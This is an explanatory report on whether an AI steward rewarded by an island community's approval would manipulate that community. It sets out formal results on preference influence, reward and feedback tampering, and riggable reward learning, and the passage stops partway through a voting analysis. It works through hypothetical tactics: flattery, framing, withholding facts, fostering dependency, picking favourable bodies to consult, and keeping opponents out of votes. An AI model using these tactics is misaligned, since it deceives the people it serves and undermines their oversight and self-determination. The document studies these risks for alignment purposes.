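# Would an AI Rewarded for a Community's Consent Manipulate That Community?

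## What it means to reward an agent for a community's consent

A consent-rewarded agent is an AI system that receives a reward, or whose goal counts as met, when a community approves of what it does. The consent signal is the measure of that approval, such as a vote, a signature, a survey answer or a council's decision. One natural use is cultural preservation, where a designer wants an AI to help a community keep its language, ceremonies or crafts alive, and scores the AI by whether the community likes the help.

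A community's approval depends on both the work and the people judging it, so an agent that talks to the community every day could raise its score by doing better work or by changing what people believe, value and feel when asked for their opinion. Nobody appears to have trained an agent on a real community's consent about its own culture, so the evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from formal models, philosophical work on consent, training experiments with simulated audiences, studies of people, and the history of companies that needed communities' consent.

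### An island and its steward

Imagined here is an island community of 100 adults whose language few children now learn. An AI steward has the job of preserving the language. Each year the steward either supports teaching led by the elders or moves everything (recordings, word lists, lesson plans) into an archive that it runs itself. At the end of the year the adults rate its work from 0 to 100, and the average is the steward's reward. At present they rate the teaching 60 and the archive 20. The steward could instead spend a year campaigning for the archive. People would rate its work 10 that year, but afterwards they would rate the archive 90.

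The set-up is plausible. *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples' rights in the age of AI*, a page from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, describes AI tools that help document endangered Indigenous languages. Grist reported on a laboratory in Norway that studies how AI can support the Sámi. Its director said that a shortage of money, not of skilled Sámi developers, holds back models built around Sámi views and norms.

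Nobody can tell from the four ratings whether the campaign was honest. The steward may have told the islanders something true and urgent, such as that the last fluent elders are ill and must be recorded now, or it may have frightened them with a story it had made up. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, their mathematical study of agents that can change the preferences by which people judge them. They could make sinister-looking influence look welcome by changing only the story around an example and keeping its mathematics fixed. We can tell from the ratings that the steward gains by changing minds, but not whether it wrongs anyone by doing so.

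### Why a designer would ask the community

Asking people whether they are happy may seem a lazy way to measure preservation. The alternatives are worse than they look.

An outsider is poorly placed to say what a culture should keep. Under UNESCO's 2015 ethical principles for safeguarding living heritage, reproduced in China Daily (2015), each community should assess the value of its own heritage, free of "external judgements of value or worth". The principles also state that everyone should respect the changing nature of that heritage and not treat authenticity as a concern. So a designer cannot simply reward the steward for keeping the island's culture as it was at a given moment.

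The designer could try rewarding the steward for something objective instead. In *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), a UNESCO expert group offers nine factors for assessing a language, including the number of speakers, transmission to children, official policy and the quality of documentation. The group warns against relying on any single factor or adding the scores together. That is sound advice for linguists, but the designer needs one number to use as the reward. Some communities, the group notes, do not want their language written down, so a steward rewarded for written teaching materials would gain by overriding them. A steward rewarded for the number of child speakers would likewise gain by overriding families who would rather raise their children in another language.

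Who has the right to decide also matters. The *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (1989), usually known as Convention 169, is a treaty of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. Article 4 calls for special measures to safeguard these peoples' cultures and forbids measures contrary to their "freely-expressed wishes". Article 7 gives them the right to decide their own priorities for development where it affects their lives, beliefs and institutions. A designer who takes this seriously will want the steward's goal to include the islanders' wishes, and a yearly rating is the obvious way to include them.

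### Free, prior and informed consent

International law sets out what a community's consent should involve in the standard of free, prior and informed consent, under which Indigenous peoples may give or withhold consent to projects that affect them. Its central text is the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations General Assembly (2007) adopted on 13 September 2007. Article 3 recognises a right to self-determination, and Articles 11, 13, 14 and 31 apply it to customs, languages, schooling and heritage. Article 19 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through the peoples' own representative institutions, to obtain their consent before adopting laws or measures that may affect them. Article 32 extends the duty to projects on their lands. Article 11 also requires redress for cultural and spiritual property taken without consent, which could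 easily apply to an archive of elders' recordings.

The 1989 convention is less strict than the Declaration. It requires consultation "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent", and it lets a government relocate a people without consent in exceptional cases, after a public procedure. Article 10 of the Declaration prohibits relocation without consent and contains no such exception.

Neither text defines "free", but UN guidance does, in nearly the same words each time. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, interprets it as the absence of coercion, intimidation and manipulation. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Elements of a common understanding of free, prior and informed consent* (2010) uses the same three words, and IPBES, the intergovernmental body for biodiversity science, adds undue influence.

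A much fuller account is the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study for the UN Human Rights Council. Its conditions reach well past the moment of signing:

- The people concerned choose their own representatives, direct the consultation, and help to set its methods, timelines and evaluation.
- Consultation starts while the project is still on the drawing board, and leaves people time to reach a decision in their own way.
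- The information is objective, accurate and clear, and covers possible harms and how far anyone could reverse the project.
- Consent belongs to the people as a collective, so individual members cannot give it on their own.
- Consent is ongoing, with set occasions for review and renewal, and a "yes" to a decision that someone has already made does not count.

Companies and communities have often disputed whether a particular agreement met these conditions, but the list is clear enough as a description of the ideal. The steward's yearly survey falls well short of it. The steward gains from a favourable answer, supplies much of the information behind it, and may even write the questions. An average of 100 private ratings is also not a collective decision under the island's own procedures.

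A deeper difference is the role of consent. In Article 4 of the convention, preservation is the task, and the people's wishes limit how anyone may pursue it. For an agent rewarded for consent, consent is itself the target. It therefore bears on everything the agent does, including how it talks to people between surveys, whereas a limit would only rule out certain measures.

Indigenous leaders already apply the standard to AI. Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Chadian activist and former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, told Obara (2026) that no AI system affecting Indigenous peoples, their data or their territories should go ahead without their free, prior and informed consent. She also wanted the technology to strengthen existing knowledge rather than replace it, a choice similar to the island's between the elders' classes and the archive. The European Union's *Panel discussion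 on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement to a UN meeting in July, reaffirmed the Declaration and welcomed what AI could do for revitalisation.

### Three things a rating can confuse

The designer hopes that a high rating means the islanders want what the steward is doing, and that if they want it, their culture will continue. But the consent signal is only the number on the survey. The islanders might give a high rating to something they would not want without the steward's influence, and even if they would want it, their language might not pass to the next generation.

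| | Elders' teaching | Archive, after the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Consent signal | 60 | 90 |
| Rating before any campaign | 60 | 20 |
| How the language continues | Children learn it from speakers | Recordings survive; the steward no longer supports the classes |

The middle row can be read in more than one way. It could refer to pre-influence preferences, meaning what the community wanted before the agent began to act on it. It could also refer to counterfactual preferences, meaning what the community would want now if the agent had never acted on it. The two diverge over time because people also change their minds without the agent's influence. After ten years, for example, a new generation of parents might have warmed to the archive even if the agent had never acted.

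A community can approve of its language and still lose it, even if nobody manipulates that approval. In a worked example, UNESCO's experts imagined a community assessing its own language. The main speakers are grandparents, so the language scores 2 out of 5 for transmission, or "severely endangered". Most members support keeping it, so it scores 4 out of 5 for attitudes. Their support is sincere, but they may soon lose the language. Documentation is graded on a separate scale, so an archive could in principle earn a language the top grade for documentation while its last speakers grew old. The experts still wanted the most complete record possible of any language that people can no longer maintain, and observed that recording a language often helps speakers recover what they had half forgotten.

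They also wrote that many Indigenous peoples associate their disadvantage with their culture and have come to believe that their languages are not worth keeping. Others give up a language because they see no alternative or don't know the long-term consequences. This complicates any appeal to uninfluenced wishes. If the islanders come to the first survey after a century of official contempt for their language, their answers will reflect other people's influence even though the steward has had none. A steward that argued against that contempt would be changing the islanders' minds, but it would arguably be doing its job.

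### Reward, policy and planning horizon

The formal side of the subject borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system tries actions, receives a number after each, and adjusts so as to collect more. That number is the reward. On the island it is the yearly rating. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for every situation it might meet. "Support the teaching every year" is a policy, and so is "campaign in the first year, then run the archive". The planning horizon, written H, is the number of steps whose rewards the agent adds up. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total

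r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H,

where r₁ is the first year's rating, r₂ the second year's, and so on. With a horizon of one year the steward compares 60 for teaching, 20 for the archive and 10 for the campaign, and supports the teaching. With a longer horizon the campaign's bad year becomes a cost that later years at 90 may repay.

Textbook reinforcement learning uses a fixed scoring rule. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on a person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. This report uses the term "preference state" instead. The agent's actions can change that state, so the islanders' rating in year five depends on their preference state that year, which the steward may have changed over the previous four years.

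Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with inaction, a policy under which the system does nothing. An influence incentive exists when every optimal policy makes people's preference state develop differently from how it would have developed under inaction. If even one of the steward's optimal policies left the islanders' preferences to develop as they would have under inaction, the steward could do equally well without influencing them, so by this definition it would have no incentive to do so. The incentive depends on how the designer scores the system and how people respond, so it can exist even for a system with nothing resembling a motive.

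A steward acts on an incentive only if its training has led it to a policy that does. Carroll and colleagues point out that some kinds of influence take many steps, and that an agent with a shorter horizon cannot carry them out in training, so it cannot learn that they increase its reward. A steward might also be bad at campaigning, or never happen to try it. Influence can occur without an incentive too, since good classes could make parents fonder of the language even if the steward gained nothing from their fondness. We therefore cannot predict what a particular system will do just by proving that an incentive exists, and one well-behaved steward is weak evidence that the incentive is absent.

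### Four routes to a higher rating

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such training may lead a model to win over its judges by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A steward that works with the same 100 people for years has more ways to win them over.

The steward can try to persuade the islanders by arguing that recordings outlast speakers, playing a dead grandmother's stories at the harvest festival, and praising them for their foresight. Some of this is legitimate argument, and some is flattery.

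Framing changes how people see a plan without changing the facts. A survey about the same plan could ask "Should our language be safe for ever?" or "Should the elders' classes lose their support?", and the two questions would very likely get different answers.

Selective information can be entirely true. The steward's annual report gives the hours of speech in the archive but leaves out how many children can hold a conversation. Such a report would fail the "informed" part of the consent standard.

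Any of these can become manipulation, meaning influence that gets agreement by bypassing people's own judgement. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins, and the UN texts that forbid it do not define it.

Dependency, by contrast, is reliance on the agent that leaves people worse off if they refuse it. Suppose the archive has run for five years. The elders are out of practice, the lesson plans exist only in the steward's system, and no islander knows how to search the recordings without it. People might now rate the archive 90 because they correctly believe that losing it would mean losing nearly everything. Their values need not have changed. The definition of an influence incentive can miss this case because it covers changes in how people judge, while dependency changes their options. The consent standard is better suited to identifying it. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights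 of Indigenous Peoples traced that standard to self-determination, which includes a people's right to be "in a position to freely refuse or accept" what others propose, and islanders who can no longer run their own classes have largely lost that position.

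## Formal analysis: when changing people's minds pays better than serving them

A designer can learn something about the steward's incentives before building it, just by drawing what causes what. The steward's policy affects its rating along two paths:

policy → work → rating

policy → preference state → rating

The designer hopes that the steward will earn its rating through the work.

### The path test

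Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned drawings of this kind, which they call causal influence diagrams, into a test. They define an "instrumental control incentive", which an agent has over some variable when controlling that variable is a means of getting reward. To apply the definition to the island, leave the steward's actual programme alone and swap in only the preference state that some other decision, d, would have produced. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy,

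E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where U is the total reward, E stands for its expected value, and U(X_d) is the reward with only the preference state X changed to what d would have made it. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the reward. The proof covers a single decision, but choosing a whole policy counts as one.

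The paper's example is a recommender system that earns reward when a user clicks on its posts. The posts also affect the user's opinions, and an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong feelings could raise the click rate. The user's opinions before the first post also affect the click rate, but the recommender has no incentive to control them because no path leads to them from its decision. Likewise, the steward has no incentive to control what the islanders thought before it arrived.

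Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can show the absence of such an incentive but never its presence. An arrow means only that one thing can affect another. If nothing the steward said could change the islanders' preferences, the diagram would still contain a path through those preferences, but the path would have no effect. A diagram also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

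Even so, it is hard to see how a consent-rewarded agent could pass. People must see what an agent has done before they can judge it, so its behaviour can affect their judgement. Ward, Everitt and colleagues make this point about human feedback in general, and find the incentive even where the agent and the person interact only once. The incentive remains if the designer gives the judges an AI adviser to warn them of manipulation. The adviser may make manipulation harder, but the feedback still depends on the judges' preferences, and the agent now has an incentive to deceive the adviser as well.

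A system that aims at a person's true well-being instead of their approval could still manipulate them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) considers such a system, which must estimate well-being from what the person does and says. The system's own actions can shape both.

Rewarding the steward for giving the islanders the right preferences is an unattractive option, for reasons Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) explain in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to write down what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and an islander's feelings about a grandmother's language seem at least as delicate.

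The definition of an influence incentive is broader than the path test because it also covers side effects. Suppose every optimal policy included classes that made parents fonder of the language, but their fondness never affected a rating. This would count as an influence incentive under the broader definition but not under the path test, because no path would lead from the fondness to the reward. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects on people's preferences are generally harmless. For the island, the two tests mostly agree, since the islanders' preferences do affect the rating.

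### Tampering with feedback

Researchers classify this problem as reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. The best-known form is wireheading, where the agent rewrites the program that computes the reward. Another form is feedback tampering, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as "Influencing users that train a learned reward model". Altering the ratings in the database would be close to wireheading, while manipulating the islanders into giving the steward higher ratings would be feedback tampering.

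Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world. An agent is supposed to carry diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the mistake, or step on two switches that set the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An agent that maximises the reward it receives uses the switches so that both are rewarded, then collects both.

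They also separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, the information it receives about the world. The two are hard to separate when the judges are people. The steward can raise its rating by persuading the islanders to care more about recordings, which changes how they score, or by leaving the number of child speakers out of its annual report, which changes the information they base their scores on.

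In the grid world, touching the switches or walking around the user counts as tampering only because the designer assumed that the agent would do neither. The mathematics itself contains only moves and rewards. The steward's designer would have to make similar assumptions about which ways of talking to the islanders are fair, which is much harder than marking squares on a grid.

### Judges who change while they judge

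To find out whether influence pays, we need numbers as well as arrows. The model that Carroll and colleagues built for this is the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- S, the possible situations in the outside world.
- Θ, the possible preference states, each written θ.
- A, the actions open to the agent.
- T, the probability of each next situation and next preference state, given the present ones and the agent's action.
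- R_θ, a scoring rule for each preference state.

With more than one scoring rule for the same event, the designer has to decide which preference state does the scoring.

Under real-time scoring, people judge each step from the preference state they are in when it happens. The agent maximises the expected value of

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ_H−1(step H−1),

where θ₀ is the preference state at the start and H is the planning horizon. Under final scoring, people look back and judge every step from the preference state they end up in:

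R_θ_H(step 0) + R_θ_H(step 1) + … + R_θ_H(step H−1).

In the main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Under real-time scoring over two steps, leaving Bob alone totals 20, while exposing him each time totals −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps the totals are 30 and 100, so exposure scores higher. Under final scoring, exposure scores higher even over a single step, because the first exposure is scored by the preferences Bob has after it converts him.

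The island works the same way. The steward can support the teaching throughout, or campaign in the first year and then run the archive. For final scoring, suppose that converted islanders, looking back, rate the campaign year 50.

| Scoring | Plan | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Teaching | 60 + 60 = 120 | 180 |
| Real-time | Campaign, then archive | 10 + 90 = 100 | 190 |
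| Final | Teaching | 60 + 60 = 120 | 180 |
| Final | Campaign, then archive | 50 + 90 = 140 | 230 |

With a yearly survey, the campaign scores higher than serving people from the third year, but with a single verdict at the end it does so over just two years. A final verdict gives the steward the most time to work on the people judging it, even though it looks like the more responsible choice because people know more by then. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time scoring to recommender systems that learn from clicks, and final scoring to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. One possible remedy is to score by the preferences people started with, or would have had without the steward, but this has its own problems.

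A 90 from a converted islander and a 60 from an unconverted one may not measure the same thing, so it may not make sense to add them. Philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons even for one person at two times. Anyone who defends real-time scoring by saying that the campaign is better, because the islanders end up happier with their steward, has to assume that the scores can be compared and added, even if each score is accurate.

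The islanders could not reliably deter the steward by rating the campaign lower while they still object to it. Carroll and colleagues consider the same remedy for Bob. If the original Bob may exaggerate his dislike to prevent his conversion, the converted Bob may exaggerate his enthusiasm to justify it, and each can keep exaggerating more to outweigh the other. The islanders are worse placed than Bob because their scale stops at 0. Even if they all gave the campaign year 0, the steward would break even over three years and come out ahead over four, by 270 to 240.

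Bob is one person, but the island has 100 adults. The paper says its model seems easy to adapt to a group's changing, aggregated preferences, but doesn't adapt it. The simplest way would be to treat the average rating as coming from one person whose preferences can change. This leaves out that the steward could also gain by choosing whom to ask.

### How long influence takes to repay its cost

Carroll and colleagues proved that the pattern in these examples is fairly general. Their Theorem 1 covers finite cases with two preference states, where the effects of every action are certain, the agent can reach a point from which it can change the person, and the change is permanent. Write r̄ for the average real-time reward per step over an endless future. If for some ε greater than 0

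r̄(some policy after the change) − r̄(best policy that never makes the change) > ε,

then real-time scoring creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof relies on the fact that a one-time loss becomes negligible when averaged over enough years. However unpopular the campaign is, it lowers the steward's reward only once, and the steward then receives a higher reward every year afterwards. Over a long horizon, the total gain grows roughly in proportion to the number of years, so it eventually exceeds any fixed loss.

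On the island the campaign costs 50 points in its first year, because the steward gets 10 where teaching would have earned 60. It then gains 30 points a year. The campaign pays when

10 + 90(H − 1) > 60H,

which is true when H is greater than 8/3, so from three years on.

The result depends less than it might seem on the assumption that people never change back. Suppose the effect of a campaign wears off and the steward must repeat it. If each campaign produces only one good year, the average is (10 + 90)/2 = 50, and teaching is better. If it produces two good years, the average is 190/3, or about 63, and the steward does best to campaign every third year forever.

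The theorem doesn't limit how long "sufficiently long" may be. If the gain per year were tiny and the sacrifice large, influence might become worthwhile only after centuries, so the theorem would matter little for an agent with a five-year contract.

### Why no horizon is safe

Making the steward look only one year ahead would stop it from campaigning, since 10 is less than 60. But it would then also ignore any losses its influence caused later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, headlines that oversell their content. Clickbait earns a click now but leaves the user disillusioned, so later recommendations do worse. A recommender that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because the later losses outweigh the click. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

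Suppose the steward can make its own version of clickbait, a flattering film about the island's year shown just before the survey. The islanders rate that year 65. Then they realise how misleading the film was, stop listening to the steward's campaigns, and rate whatever it does 40 from then on.

| Years ahead | Best plan | Total | Next best without the film or campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Film | 65 | 60 |
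| 2 | Teaching, then film | 125 | 120 |
| 3 | Campaign, then archive for two years | 190 | 180 |

A one-year steward shows the film, and a three-year steward campaigns. A two-year steward's behaviour depends on whether its horizon is fixed or rolling. On a fixed two-year contract, it teaches for the first year and shows the film at the end, when it no longer has to live with the consequences. If it instead looks two years ahead and replans each year, it always plans to teach now and show the film next year, so it never shows the film. The rolling horizon gives good behaviour only because of the numbers in this example, and a designer would rarely know the real numbers.

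The incentive to influence people can also appear and disappear as the horizon lengthens. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile up to five steps, worthwhile from six to fifteen, and no longer worthwhile from sixteen. In another, it is worthwhile for every odd horizon and no even one. They do not expect such alternation in practice, but the first case is easy to imagine with a novelty that takes time to set up and eventually wears off. A real agent can also influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds, so a designer who lengthens the horizon to eliminate clickbait may give a recommender enough time to learn to make users addicted.

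It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video separately but learned from the length of the whole viewing session. Such a system can learn which sequences of videos keep people watching without planning them. Similarly, if a designer scored each of the steward's conversations by the next annual survey, the steward could learn to carry out a year-long campaign even if it handled each conversation separately.

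### People who approve of anything

So far the steward has had to win people over to something in particular. It might earn more by making them easier to please. If islanders gave a rating of 10 in the first year and then 95 to anything the steward did in the next two, it would earn 200 over three years, more than it would from the archive campaign.

Real-time scoring can favour influence even when nobody wants it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in the ordinary state scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and in the altered state scores inaction 25 and influence 20. The person prefers inaction in both states. Yet over three steps inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Because the altered person gives higher scores, the agent overrides a preference that the person holds throughout.

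Making people approve of everything may be the worst outcome for cultural preservation, because the rating would no longer depend on the steward's work and the steward would gain nothing by doing any. A steward that had persuaded the islanders to value the archive would still have to run a good one. The manipulation would also be harder to detect. Stewards with different programmes would all benefit from a public that says yes to everything, so they could all push the islanders in the same direction. A designer who checks only whether they push towards different values could then miss the manipulation.

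By the same reasoning, the steward has an incentive not to make its judges more discerning. Adults who became fluent would notice mistakes in the lessons that they used to miss. These fluent adults might be what the language needs and still lower the steward's score.

### Would a trained steward pursue its rating?

All of this describes the best policy for collecting reward, which a trained system need not follow. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with reward does not generally produce systems that seek reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button exists, but its training has not strengthened computations aimed at getting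 the button pressed, so it has no particular reason to seize the button.

Reinforcement learning has been proven to reach an optimal policy under certain conditions. Turner argues that these conditions don't hold in the real world, where no sensible agent tries everything. He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. He notes that evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success but did not produce people whose main concern is achieving it.

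If Turner is right, we cannot infer from Theorem 1 that a steward will compute the value of a campaign and launch one. How much this should reassure us depends on how developers build the steward.

Turner's essay is about "model-free" training, which adjusts a system's tendencies directly rather than having it choose actions by predicting their results. A steward would be pursuing its rating by design if it forecast next year's survey under several plans and picked the plan with the highest forecast, or if its developers told it to keep approval high. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner also wrote that he had not yet analysed systems that begin as language models, which is how a developer would most likely build a steward today.

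Even for model-free training, the objection is weaker here than in the robot's case. Turner observes that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always goes with reward. For the robot, that is rubbish in the bin. The steward's designer defined reward as the islanders' approval, so approval is the one thing that always goes with a high reward, while children speaking the language goes with it only sometimes. A steward could therefore learn to get people to say yes, which is what its designer rewarded, without caring about reward itself.

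Influence also does not require a plan. If a flattering report happens to come before a high rating, training will tend to strengthen flattery. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intention, which concerns why it chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns what would benefit an optimal policy. A steward could drift into manipulation without intending it in the paper's sense. Turner's objection therefore holds best for a steward that does not plan by predicting ratings and whose training never happened to reward influence, though nobody can establish the second condition by argument alone.

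### When good service is the cheapest route

There is a more cheerful objection. People tend to approve of good work, so an agent that wants approval may find that doing the work is the easiest way to get it. On some numbers this is correct. Let s be the rating that the steward can earn by teaching. The campaign pays when

10 + 90(H − 1) > sH, or H > 80/(90 − s).

With the classes rated 60, the campaign benefits the steward from the third year. If the steward improved the classes until the islanders rated them 85, the campaign would benefit it only from the seventeenth year, and at 90 or above it never would. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that, in the limiting case, an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum everywhere. Influence also brings no benefit if it makes people harder to please, so an agent would have no reason to convert Bob if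 his converted self scored everything at −100.

So the objection holds when honest work earns nearly as much as any change of mind could, or when changing minds means giving up a lot of reward, has short-lived effects or is likely to backfire. The objection gets weaker as the agent becomes more persuasive. If the steward could campaign tactfully enough to earn 50 in the first year, instead of the clumsy campaign's 10, campaigning would earn more than honest work over two years.

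The objection also overlooks that the steward can serve the islanders and influence them at the same time. It could teach superbly and, in the same lessons, make remarks that leave them a little more grateful to it. If the remarks add even one point to later ratings and don't otherwise reduce the steward's reward, every optimal policy with a horizon of two years or more includes them. The steward would have an influence incentive even though most of its approval would come from good teaching. An endangered language is a hard case for the optimist because the work gets more difficult as the last fluent speakers die, while daily teaching gives the steward many chances to persuade.

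## Formal analysis of groups: choosing whom to ask and how to count

So far the islanders have acted as a single judge whose preferences the steward can change. A real community's answer also depends on which members answer and how someone adds the answers up. The steward could therefore get a different answer from the same people without changing what any of them thinks. In the drawing of what causes what, this adds a third path to the rating:

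policy → who answers and how the answers count → rating

Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive does not cover this path, because nobody's preference state has to change. The path test covers it only if the designer includes the path in the diagram.

### Picking which parent to ask

A designer who distrusts ratings might tell the steward to find out what the community wants and then do that. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied such agents, which learn their reward function while acting on it, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Armstrong and colleagues assume that banking brings rewards more easily, so banking is worth 10 to a child with the banking goal, while medicine is worth only 1 to a child with the medical goal.

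In general, the learning process gives a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. Weighting the reward functions by these probabilities gives an average reward function,

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R.

The process is unriggable if, at every stage, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can steer the expected result by its own actions. Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition: facts about the world settle the reward function, and the agent can only discover them. Then

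P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The agent's actions can change what it knows about μ, but not which reward function goes with each μ.

The child's case can have any of these properties, depending on what the parents would say. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one only reveals their shared view, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the odds of each career are the same whichever parent the child asks. The process is then unriggable, but the child can still influence it, because the choice of parent decides the career whenever the parents disagree.

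In the island case, an elders' council and a youth assembly take the place of the parents, and the elders' teaching and the archive take the place of the careers. If the archive is the easier goal to do well at, and the steward knows that the elders would choose the teaching and the young people the archive, it will ask the youth assembly. It can do this without lying to anyone, and afterwards it can point to the assembly's real decision. The designer could prevent this by naming one body in advance, but would then have to decide who speaks for the island, a question that communities and companies have fought over in practice.

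### A pointless trip and a question never asked

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example on a small grid. The agent starts with the father one square to the west, the mother two squares to the east, money just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. They trained the agents by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and ran it 1,000 times for each set-up. For comparison, they trained a second agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say, whether or not the agent asked her.

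In the first set-up, the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". The comparison agent goes straight to the money and earns 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent walks to the mother and back before going to the money, which takes five moves in all and leaves it with 9.5. The trip gives it no new information, but the money counts in full only once the mother has said "banker".

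Going straight north would have earned more under both reward functions, so the agent loses reward whichever career is right. The loss can be much larger. If asking the mother reduced the reward by a whole point, a child in the original example would still ask her and collect 9, because asking the father would lead to a goal worth 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy is certain to sacrifice reward under every one of them. On the island, the steward might hold an expensive consultation only because it knows the result and needs the mandate.

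When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent doesn't ask, because asking would commit it to the goal worth 1. Until it asks, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it goes for the money and records a value of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It earns −0.1 by the goal that both parents would have given it, while the comparison agent fetches the stethoscope and earns 0.9. A steward in this position would build the archive and keep postponing the consultation.

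This second failure depends on how the designer scores a missing answer. Armstrong and colleagues' agent gives an unasked question half the value of a yes. Under the standard of free, prior and informed consent, a community that has not answered has not consented. If the designer therefore scored unapproved plans at 0, the steward would have a reason to ask, but it could still choose whom to ask.

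In a third set-up, the agent doesn't know what either parent will say. It asks the father because he is nearer, and expects to earn 5.2. It earns only 2.45 on average when judged by the mother's answer, because it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree. But the mother's answer counts as correct only because the experimenters chose it as the standard. If the elders and the young people have equally good claims to speak for the island, there is no agreed "true" value against which to measure the steward's result.

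Making the process unriggable is not enough either. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play white or black in a chess game, depending on a coin flip, and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that the reward will favour white is still one half, so the process counts as unriggable. But the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, a steward that thought a vote equally likely to go either way could swap the two columns of the tally sheet without changing the expected result.

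That leaves uninfluenceable learning, which is hard to combine with consent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Consent is supposed to be ongoing, so the islanders must be free to revise their answer, and the steward can try to influence those revisions. To prevent this, the designer would have to define "asking" and "the community" rigorously before the steward starts work.

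### Forty-six out of a hundred

Suppose the island must vote on whether the archive should replace the elders' classes. Of the 100 adults, 46 are in favour and 54 against. Everyone would vote sincerely, and the plan needs more than half of the votes cast. The steward is rewarded only if it passes.

| What the steward does | Votes in favour | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuades 5 opponents | 51 of 100 | 5 |
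| Keeps 9 opponents off the roll | 46 of 91 | 0 |
| Holds the vote when 9 opponents are away | 46 of 91 | 0 |
| Registers 9 supporters who live abroad | 55 of 109 | 0 |
| Takes the question to a council of seven | 4 of 7 | 0, if four members already agree |

The steward starts eight votes behind. Persuading an opponent closes the gap by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it, while excluding an opponent closes it by one. The steward can therefore win by persuading five opponents or excluding nine, so exclusion is easier if it takes less than five-ninths as much effort per person as persuasion. Choosing the date of the vote may exclude people with no effort. If nine opponents work on a fishing boat that leaves in June, the steward only has to propose a vote in June. This works because the rule counts votes cast. If the plan needed the support of more than half of the adults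 on the roll, the absent crew would in effect vote no, although removing them from the roll would still help the steward.

The council's answer depends on who sits on it. If the islanders drew its seven members by lot, at least four would be supporters about 41% of the time, even though most adults oppose the plan. A steward that could ask for a new draw after each refusal would get a yes within three draws about 80% of the time. If the council is permanent and has three supporters, the steward needs to persuade one person instead of five.

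The steward can also get the archive approved with minority support by grouping the voters. If the steward holds five meetings of 20 people and reports how many meetings approved, the 46 supporters can carry four of the five, with 11 in each. Changing the options on the ballot can have the same effect. Suppose the ballot offers the archive, morning classes and evening classes, and the option with the most votes wins. If the 54 opponents split 30 to 24 between the two kinds of class, the archive wins with 46.

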